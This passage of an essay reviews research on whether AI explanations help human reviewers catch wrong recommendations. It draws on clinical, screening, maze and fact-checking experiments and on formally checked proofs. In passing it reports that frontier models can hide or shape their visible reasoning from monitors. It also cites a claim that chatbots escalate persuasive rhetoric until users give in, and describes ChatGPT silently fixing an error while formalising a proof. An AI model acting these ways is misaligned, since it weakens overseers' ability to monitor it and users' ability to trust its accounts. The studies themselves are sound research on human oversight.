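Heat maps produced similar results among doctors. In a randomised trial published in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure using chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw heat maps. In other cases they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Those predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

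The difference of about two points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

Explanations do not always make people accept more wrong recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot experiment in which people who saw feature weights followed an average of 62.5% of the wrong recommendations. The researchers found no increase over people who saw no explanation, but individuals varied widely, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

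### The innovation screeners

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social enterprises, receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half of them at a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge to study how written rationales affect screeners.

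The screeners applied five criteria. Three were factual questions of whether the project had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. The other two required judgement about whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed each application on each criterion and recommended passing 20 of the 48.

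Each screener decided on 10 to 30 applications under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, and the recommendations with a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. Everyone could read the full applications, but a timer limited them to two and a half minutes for each one.

Of the 228 participants, 72 were experts, drawn from MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 included 113 undergraduate business students. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the technology consultancy Okoone, both wrongly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators. The distinction mattered little, because AI advice shifted the overall decisions of experts and non-experts by similar amounts.

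The 3,002 decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations at the following rates.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Applications | No AI shown | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

A recommendation without a rationale shifted screeners' judgements substantially in every row. Adding the rationale shifted them further only in the last row, by about 12 percentage points. The small difference in the middle row was not significant.

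More agreement with GPT-4 is an improvement only if GPT-4 was right, and the 2025 paper does not separate GPT-4's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, nevertheless called the rationales "particularly effective" on matters of judgement, where screeners followed them more.

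A 2026 revision of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. According to Wright and Okoone, recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led screeners to pass fewer applications that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the experts would have advanced. That is, screeners accepted more of GPT-4's rejections, both right and wrong. Okoone reports that the researchers can imagine such caution being useful in fraud detection or compliance. A programme looking for unusual ideas, however, loses good projects this way, and nobody notices because a rejected project gets no chance to prove itself there.

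The different versions of the study differ on how much harm the rationales did. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners with either form of AI help outperformed those without it, and the rationales added no further benefit. The earlier paper includes a separate check based on ratings by MIT Solve judges. For likely impact, the judges rated applications passed by unaided screeners 0.21 points higher than those the screeners rejected. The gap was 0.36 points with bare recommendations and 0.29 with rationales. For feasibility, the gap was slightly larger with rationales (0.44) than with bare recommendations (0.42). The evidence that rationales failed to improve decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led to worse decisions than bare recommendations did. It is also uncertain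 which early projects deserve a second look, even when four experts have judged them.

### Explanations that arouse suspicion

An explanation can also make people reject more of an AI's recommendations. Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin led an experiment in which an AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, some participants saw highlighted words relevant to the occupation, and others saw highlighted words related to gender. Those shown the gender-related highlights were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those shown the occupation-related ones.

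Their overrides were no more accurate, and neither set of highlights made participants more accurate than people who saw no explanation. The additional overrides seem to have created about as many errors as they corrected. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* attributes them to suspicion of gender bias. The suspicion may have been reasonable, but evidence that a system is unfair does not necessarily show which of its answers are wrong. A model that relies on the word "she" can still be right that a particular woman is a teacher.

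The relevant highlights also misled participants, who often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias and were less inclined to override it. A model can still pick up gender from words that seem neutral but are more common in one sex's biographies.

A correct recommendation can also come with a wrong explanation. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined this combination in a study of 136 people who identified bird species with an AI's help. The study varied how assertive the explanations were and took participants' expertise into account. Incorrect explanations and expertise both affected how far people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. This complicates the advice to read explanations critically. If the AI is right to refuse the water claim but cites the wrong clause of the policy, an assessor who overrides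 the refusal because of that mistake rejects a correct recommendation.

### Why explanations increase acceptance

People may treat any explanation as a sign of competence, in which case its content should hardly matter. An experiment by Lai and Tan, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, comes close to showing this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports their ranking of the conditions by how often people accepted the AI's answer and how well they performed. An answer with a random heat map ranked above the answer alone, a genuine heat map ranked higher, and a plain statement of the AI's accuracy ranked highest. Random highlights contain no reasoning that could have persuaded anyone. Performance probably rose along with acceptance because the AI was much better than people at the task.

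But content does matter in other settings, or gendered highlights would not have led to more overrides than relevant ones. The MIT Solve results are also awkward for this account, because the rationales should then have increased agreement with factual rejections too. (Screeners already followed about 80% of those, which left less room for an increase.)

Fluent persuasion explains the MIT Solve results better. A well-written argument should influence readers most when they have no definite fact to set against it, and the rationales affected only rejections on matters of judgement. In their later analysis, Lane and colleagues found that agreement depended on how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent across the criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the assessments are correct when one model has written all five from the same application.

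Those rationales were fixed, whereas a reviewer who questions a chatbot gets a new argument each time. MIT Sloan quotes Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, on what he calls "persuasion bombing", in which a language model produces increasingly forceful rhetoric in support of its output until the person accepts it. When this happens, asking the model to justify its output is a poor substitute for checking other sources.

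People may also accept a recommendation because checking it is too much work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which people could check an AI's work by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) gives a related account based on dual-process theory, in which people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only some of the time. On either account, a reviewer will use an explanation to find errors when it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch.

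The MIT Solve screeners' decision times with and without rationales differed by only about two seconds per application, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the rationales did not simply save effort. Five rationales of 200 words each come to about 1,000 words, more than most people can read in two and a half minutes. Reading them took time away from the application, so screeners could have spent less time on the evidence without changing their total time.

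The 2026 revision, as quoted by Wright, similarly concludes that rationales work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The mouse clicks recorded in the earlier version are weak support for this, partly because clicks don't show whether someone was checking a claim. In that version's regression, more clicks went with fewer passes in the group without AI (a coefficient of −0.39 on the logarithm of clicks), and the relationship was weaker but still negative with rationales (−0.11). This implies that screeners with rationales who clicked more overrode factual rejections slightly less often, although Lane and colleagues report that they were more likely to do so.

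A fourth account is that explanations confirm what reviewers already think. The averages from MIT Solve are evidence against this, because the rationales had the most effect on applications that GPT-4 recommended rejecting on matters of judgement, and unaided screeners rejected only 24% of those. However, the screeners did not record an opinion before they saw the AI's. Some may have had a vague doubt about an application they would otherwise have passed, and the rationale gave them a reason to act on it. An experiment would need to record each person's first impression to separate confirmation from persuasion.

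Current evidence best supports the view that written rationales persuade reviewers to accept recommendations, and the effort that checking takes probably adds to this effect. The random heat map is the clearest evidence that an explanation can raise acceptance without giving any reason.

### Does a rationale report the model's reasoning?

A rationale may not tell reviewers how the model reached its recommendation. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compares a deep learning system's ability to recognise a cat to a gut instinct. He told Communications of the ACM that giving reasons afterwards, such as pointy ears, is a different task from recognising the cat. According to the article, explanations produced separately may be more plausible than accurate.

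The MIT Solve rationales could influence GPT-4's decisions, because the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it gave a probability. But they may not fully explain those decisions. Lane and colleagues describe them as plausible narratives, not as a record of the model's internal workings.

Newer models write much longer reasoning before they answer, but this may not be a better record of how they reached the answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models can increasingly work through difficult problems with no visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when instructed to. The institute still considers visible reasoning valuable because no other method can fully replace it.

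The institute is concerned with overseeing AI systems that may misbehave, but the findings are also relevant to ordinary review. If a model can decide a hard claim without writing down the steps, the explanation beside its recommendation may omit the steps that decided it. Often the assessor doesn't see the model's longer written reasoning either, only a short rationale produced after it.

A rationale that accurately described the model's reasoning would not solve her problem either, since the model may have misread the file. But even an inaccurate account of that reasoning may still contain a true and useful statement about the file. If it cites corrosion on page two of the plumber's report, she can check that page without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

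### Uses beyond the single decision

Explanations can be more useful to someone who examines many decisions than to someone who has to make one. A clinician who sees an irrelevant region highlighted on a heat map may take it for a quirk of that X-ray, but a developer who sees the same region highlighted in hundreds of X-rays has found a fault in the model and can correct it before another clinician uses it.

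Explanations also give people something to dispute. A householder who learns only that the insurer has refused her claim can do little except complain. If she learns that the insurer blamed a gradual leak, she can send the plumber's invoice for repairing a burst pipe. She also knows facts the assessor doesn't and has a stronger incentive than the assessor to challenge the decision.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that explanations can show a decision-maker that an AI is unfair. Participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendations. Such an override may be right on grounds of fairness even if it lowers the lender's profit. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions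 and avoided the explanations, which Chan considers consistent with wilful ignorance. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

Explanations may help professionals learn when to doubt a decision, even if they do not immediately improve it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images with AI help. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. A doctor who knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist.

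In a second experiment, Chan found that explanations improved decisions when they complemented information that only the participant had, though participants undervalued them. In the water claim, for example, the explanation might show that the AI relied on the stains in the photographs. An assessor who has already studied those stains could then avoid counting them twice. If she has also spoken to the householder, who described a sudden flood, she would know that the AI made its recommendation without that information.

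## When a reviewer can check an answer without solving the problem

Explanations rarely made reviewers better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but in a few experiments they did. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person determine whether the answer is correct, which could account for both results.

In their argument, a reviewer who sees only a recommendation can either accept it, which makes the human-AI pair as accurate as the AI, or solve the problem herself, which makes the pair as accurate as she is. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer leaves her with the same choice, because plausible reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. But if she can use the explanation to test the answer, she can keep the answers that pass and solve the problem herself only when one fails. The pair can then outperform both the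 reviewer and the AI, even if the AI is much weaker than she is, as Avery and Blake did with an AI that was right 10% of the time.

### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI states whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the answer. Working alone, she may have to explore every dead end. If the AI draws a path, she only has to follow it and check that it crosses no walls, so the work is proportional to the path's length.

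Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. No known method finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each link. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, and three-colouring is among the hardest of these.

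A computer can easily solve a maze by spreading outwards from the entrance until it has visited every square it can reach, so the comparison with NP is loose. But people find it much easier to trace a given route than to search a large maze, and Fok and Weld's argument depends only on that difference.

The check works in one direction. A legal path proves that the exit can be reached, but a path through a wall proves only that the AI drew a bad path. There may be another route, and the reviewer has to look for it. If the AI's answer is that no path exists, it has nothing to draw. (It could instead mark an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit.)

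A small change in the question can make the answer impossible to verify from the AI's explanation. Suppose the reviewer has to decide which of three exits from a maze is nearest, and the AI draws a path to the one it recommends. She can confirm that the path is legal, but not that the other two exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The second prediction assumes that she can trust each path to be the shortest. Unless the maze has no loops, and so only one route to each exit, she would still have to search for shorter routes.

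### A birthplace and a film review

Two explanations can look alike even though only one lets the reader check the answer without redoing the task. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, in which the critic praises the special effects. The critic later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the review and reasonably support the AI's answer, but the critic's verdict depends on the whole review. To check the answer, the reader has to read all of it, which is the original task.

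The AI's explanation in the water claim could be of either kind. Highlighted phrases from across the file would leave the assessor in the same position as the reader of the film review. If the screen opened the plumber's report at the sentence the AI relied on, she could see within seconds whether the AI had misread it. This check is also one-sided. If the sentence describes a sudden break, the AI's reason for refusing the claim is wrong. If it describes slow seepage, the refusal is probably right, but another page may qualify what the plumber wrote.

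These checks work even if the AI found the sentence only after reaching its answer. Fok and Weld note that a list of every weight in a large linear model would be entirely faithful to the model's reasoning, but that nobody could use it to verify an answer.

### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld compared their account with 25 papers covering 29 combinations of task and explanation. For each combination, they recorded whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI performed better together than either did alone.

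| Does the explanation allow verification? | Pair outperformed both | Ambiguous | Pair did not outperform both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three ambiguous cases, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may not have helped.

The theory fits all 29 entries, and a random pick of five would have about one chance in 119,000 of matching exactly the five successes. But Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain published results, so they could have known how each experiment turned out when they decided whether its explanation was checkable.

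Some of those classifications are debatable. Fok and Weld class written arguments about law school admission questions as uncheckable, although the questions have definite answers and a careful reader can test an argument for one. They also class two experiments differently, although both used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. They call the rationale checkable in the experiment that succeeded, where it was interactive, and uncheckable in the one that failed. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that success in 2022, and researchers have since reinterpreted it.

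Many of the failures involved forecasts or matters of opinion, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a comment was toxic, while all five successes involved questions with definite answers. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of a checkable explanation from that of an easier kind of question. A better test would keep the question the same and change how easily people can check the explanation.

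### The price of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, one of the five successes. Online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

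The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so they expected the path to help only where it saved a lot of work. In mazes with 10 squares a side, people with the path accepted wrong answers about as often as people without it, and at 25 there was no clear difference either. At 50, the path reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy. Because the AI was right four times in five, greater suspicion alone would probably not have raised accuracy.

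When the researchers wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it as a line, people accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no path at all. People given the words had to match them to the maze one step at a time. This comparison supports Fok and Weld's argument better than their table does, because the problem, the AI's answers and the content of the explanation all stayed the same.

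In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though each saw only about three wrong answers. The result is striking, but the setup is an odd model for review because software that can colour the line blue has already detected the error and could reject the answer without a person.

A larger bonus also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. The 114 participants in one experiment earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Later, 76 other people could give up some of their pay in exchange for an explanation. Those offered both kinds gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written explanation, so they apparently had some sense of which would save them work.

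In the simplest calculation, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If one refusal in ten is wrong, a wrong refusal costs a householder $3,000, and opening the plumber's report always reveals the mistake, then opening it is worth up to $300. But the assessor who spends time checking doesn't bear the householder's loss, so if the insurer judges her by how many files she closes, she may be better off leaving the report unopened. The 50-cent bonus worked because the person who did the checking also received the benefit.

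Solving mazes for small bonuses carries much lower stakes than deciding insurance claims, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know how far their results extend to higher-stakes work. They also made the explanations unusually dependable, always showing a legal path when the answer was right and an illegal one when it was wrong.

### Good reasons for wrong answers, and the reverse

Outside such experiments, a wrong answer can come with a reason that looks sound, as with the film review. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom expose an error plainly. A plain case would be an AI that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, which should alarm any doctor.

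A careful reviewer won't reject a correct answer just because the AI gives a bad reason for it, such as citing the wrong clause of the policy. But Fok and Weld point out that she still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

However, an explanation can help a reviewer check an answer even if it leaves some of the work to be done. A line that covers 90% of the route through a maze leaves only a short search, and Fok and Weld expect it would still help. Similarly, an AI that directed the assessor to the right three pages of a 60-page file would make checking easier, even if she had to interpret them herself.

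### What the reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs some knowledge of the subject to check an answer. A person can check a path through a maze because she knows that it must not cross a wall. A highlighted area in a scan for prostate cancer is useful only to someone who knows where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. An assessor who doesn't know which kinds of pipe damage take months to develop could read the decisive sentence in the plumber's report without understanding why it matters.

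Psychologists who study groups have a name for this property of a problem. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the idea of demonstrability in 1980, in a study of six-person groups. As Fok and Weld summarise it, a solution is demonstrable under four conditions:

- The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics in which to state the problem.
- The available information is sufficient for a solution.
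- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
- The member who has the solution has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin called a problem intellective if its answer could be shown to be correct. At the other end of his scale are judgmental tasks, such as questions of taste, on which a group can reach agreement but cannot prove anyone right. In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis reported that groups working on mathematical problems needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it.

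Human review of AI resembles a two-member group in which the AI may have the right answer and the person makes the final decision. The third condition explains how a reviewer can be useful even if she can't solve the problem herself. But she must be able to recognise a correct answer, and her job title does not guarantee that she can. Later research on teams supports this emphasis on recognition. The University of Kansas article *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) describes work by Nate Meikle and colleagues, who concluded that groups decide better when members can show that their own proposals are correct and recognise when other people's are.

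Tasks labelled "intellective" can differ in ways that matter to a reviewer. *The Task Space* gives the examples of a crossword and an algebraic equation, which both have correct answers but require different knowledge. They also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can put a proposed solution back into the equation and see whether the two sides match. But a crossword answer can fit the squares and still be wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't know the word may not be able to tell.

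### A proof that nobody has to read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small program called the kernel applies the basic rules of logic to the code and looks for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

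According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. They had run several independent checkers on it, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof, so nobody had to understand the proof to know that it was correct. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

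The 17 million lines are a certificate that made the proof much faster to check than to find. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that mathematicians had sought a proof for 167 years, while one of the checkers needed 28 minutes. As with the maze, the check works in only one direction, because a gap in the code would not have shown that the hypothesis was false.

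People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. A user can even redefine the whole numbers, which changes what a familiar-looking theorem means. The kernel would accept a valid proof in either case.

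People had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement of it for Mathlib, whose maintainers checked that the translation was correct. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and its formal statement takes up one line. A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function that the line depends on, but checking both is far less work than reading the proof. A separate program then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

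The reference manual for Lean lists what a person must still trust after the strictest check, including the soundness of Lean's logic, the checking software, and the absence of human error in the statement being proved. Using several independent checkers reduces the risk from faulty software but doesn't protect against a wrong statement.

A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the written explanation beside it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution, as both a paper and Lean code, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they differ. In one place, for example, the paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves, and the two reach their estimates by different methods. The researchers accept that the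 code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code cannot show that the paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

In another, simpler case, the researchers gave ChatGPT a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so anyone who judged the original argument by the successful check would have approved a mistake. An insurer could make the same error by confirming that a refusal is right and then sending the householder the AI's unchecked reasons for it.

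### Forecasts

When a parole board receives a forecast that a prisoner will not reoffend, nothing in the file can verify it, because the outcome is still in the future. The same is true of a forecast that a job applicant will do well. Fok and Weld class predictions of reoffending as judgmental tasks, and note that chance limits how far anyone can verify a recommendation that depends on such predictions.

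Suppose an AI recommends releasing 1,000 prisoners, each of whom has a 30% risk of reoffending, and that this figure reflects everything anyone could know at the time. About 300 of the recommendations will turn out to be wrong, but the board cannot tell those 300 prisoners from the other 700 when it decides. If it rejects a fifth of the recommendations, it will stop about 60 of the wrong ones and 140 of the right ones. Its catch rate and false rejection rate will both be about 20%, which gives a d′ of about zero however carefully its members read the files.

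Real forecasts leave out some information, so a reviewer may do better. A board member might discover that the AI counted another man's conviction against the prisoner, or that the prisoner will have a job and a home after release. She can verify these facts, and they may justify overriding the recommendation. But they only change the estimate of the risk, and she still can't tell from them whether this prisoner will reoffend.

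Researchers can check the forecasts as a group some years later by measuring whether about 30% of the prisoners in that risk category reoffended. They can count only prisoners the board released, just as an employer can assess the job performance only of applicants it hired.

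## Experiments that give reviewers evidence instead of a verdict

A system could show the assessor the relevant part of the plumber's report and let her draw the conclusion, instead of recommending a refusal. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a similar approach called "evaluative AI", which would set out the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Fok and Weld argue that help is useful only when it makes verification easier. If they are right, such evidence should help a reviewer more than an argument for a conclusion the AI has already reached.

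In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that the model's explanations made checking efficient, but people were more likely to accept false claims the model supported. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that retrieved text did not cause this over-reliance. They also note that explanations of both sides have made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

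### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

In a study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's work help people judge whether a sentence is accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The participants were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking, and they could search the web themselves.

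A second AI model acted as a fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show participants any part of this output and hide the rest. In the main comparison, one group worked without help and nine others each saw a different display, from search results alone to the full output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

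The results below cover the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts were correct for only 60.5% of them, which is worse than people did without help.

| What participants saw | Right overall | Right when the fact-checker was right | Right when the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
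| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy. The same calculation reproduces the other two rows to within about a tenth of a point.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy by eight points when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did even better when the fact-checker was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not remove this over-reliance. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also lowered accuracy, while the smaller drop with a verdict alone was not statistically significant.

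These figures can also show whether the displays changed people's discrimination (d′), meaning how well they told the fact-checker's right verdicts from its wrong ones, or only their threshold (c) for rejecting a verdict. We can count a participant as rejecting the fact-checker's verdict whenever her own judgement is the opposite, even if she never saw the verdict. Without help, the catch rate is then 61.5%, the false rejection rate is 28.7% and d′ is 0.85. Quotations raise d′ to about 1.18 and barely move the threshold, from 0.13 to 0.23. With the reasoning and verdict added, d′ falls back to about 0.95 and the threshold rises to 0.60. So the quotations seem to have improved discrimination, whereas the reasoning and verdict mostly made people readier to agree. These are calculations from group averages, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 is too small to mean much.

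Quotations can help even when the verdict is wrong, because the fact-checker may have found the right page and misread it. Someone who sees only the quotations can then draw a better conclusion than the fact-checker did. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was correct, not by whether the quotations were.

Search results alone did not help, and neither did a display of the fact-checker's arguments for both verdicts. Participants may have ignored them. The two-sided display contained twice as much text as the next longest, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. A short selection from the search results did help, so it matters who makes the selection.

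Every display made people slower than they were without help, and quotations slowed them more than some displays that included a verdict. Financial incentives didn't stop over-reliance, although they had in the maze experiments. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people when the fact-checker was wrong. Among participants offered the bonus, quotations raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was no longer a significant improvement.

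### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and an unaided participant 75.1%. Assistance narrowed the gap, but assisted people still did not match the fact-checker. Jain and colleagues therefore divided the sentences between the fact-checker and people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded any output in the wrong format and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. People decided the sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, and the fact-checker's verdict stood for the rest.

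This sent 280 sentences to people. The fact-checker judged roughly 169 of them correctly, while a majority vote of unaided participants judged roughly 200 correctly. Those 30 or so extra correct answers raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, participants saw search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct on roughly 237 of the 280, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. The combination was therefore more accurate than either people or the AI alone, even though the AI was much more accurate than people overall.

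Routing by confidence, however, leaves most of the work without human review. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that no participant decided, so even perfect reviewers could not have corrected more than half of its errors. An insurer using this arrangement would send the assessor only the claims on which its software had low confidence. If the software misread the plumber's report with high confidence, she would never see the file. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it might work less well on new ones.

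The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due to the evidence alone either. The unaided judgements came from the first round of the study, and people who had already taken part could join the later round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

Their third wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, individual participants working without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Accuracy was 90.3% when the uncertain sentences went to unaided people, 90.5% when those people saw search results and quotations, and 88.9% when they saw the fullest display, which included the reasoning, verdict and confidence score. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals who saw the fullest display were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who had no help, who were right 74.1% of the time.

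The benefit of the evidence disappeared with practice, and the fullest display did harm. Practised participants may have become good enough at searching to find the same quotations themselves. Similarly, an experienced assessor who knows to turn straight to the plumber's report might gain little from a screen that opens it for her. The screen could still help her if the decisive sentence were somewhere she wouldn't think to look.

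### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a task closer to the assessor's. They asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers about details such as where the research took place and what it found. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used these for about 30% of the answers. One article described how conservationists in Scotland protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. A wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada.

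The experiment had three groups of 54 people. One could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
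| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False rejection rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ (calculated) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. The last four rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Let C be the catch rate and F the false rejection rate. Then

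accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × C

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

C = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

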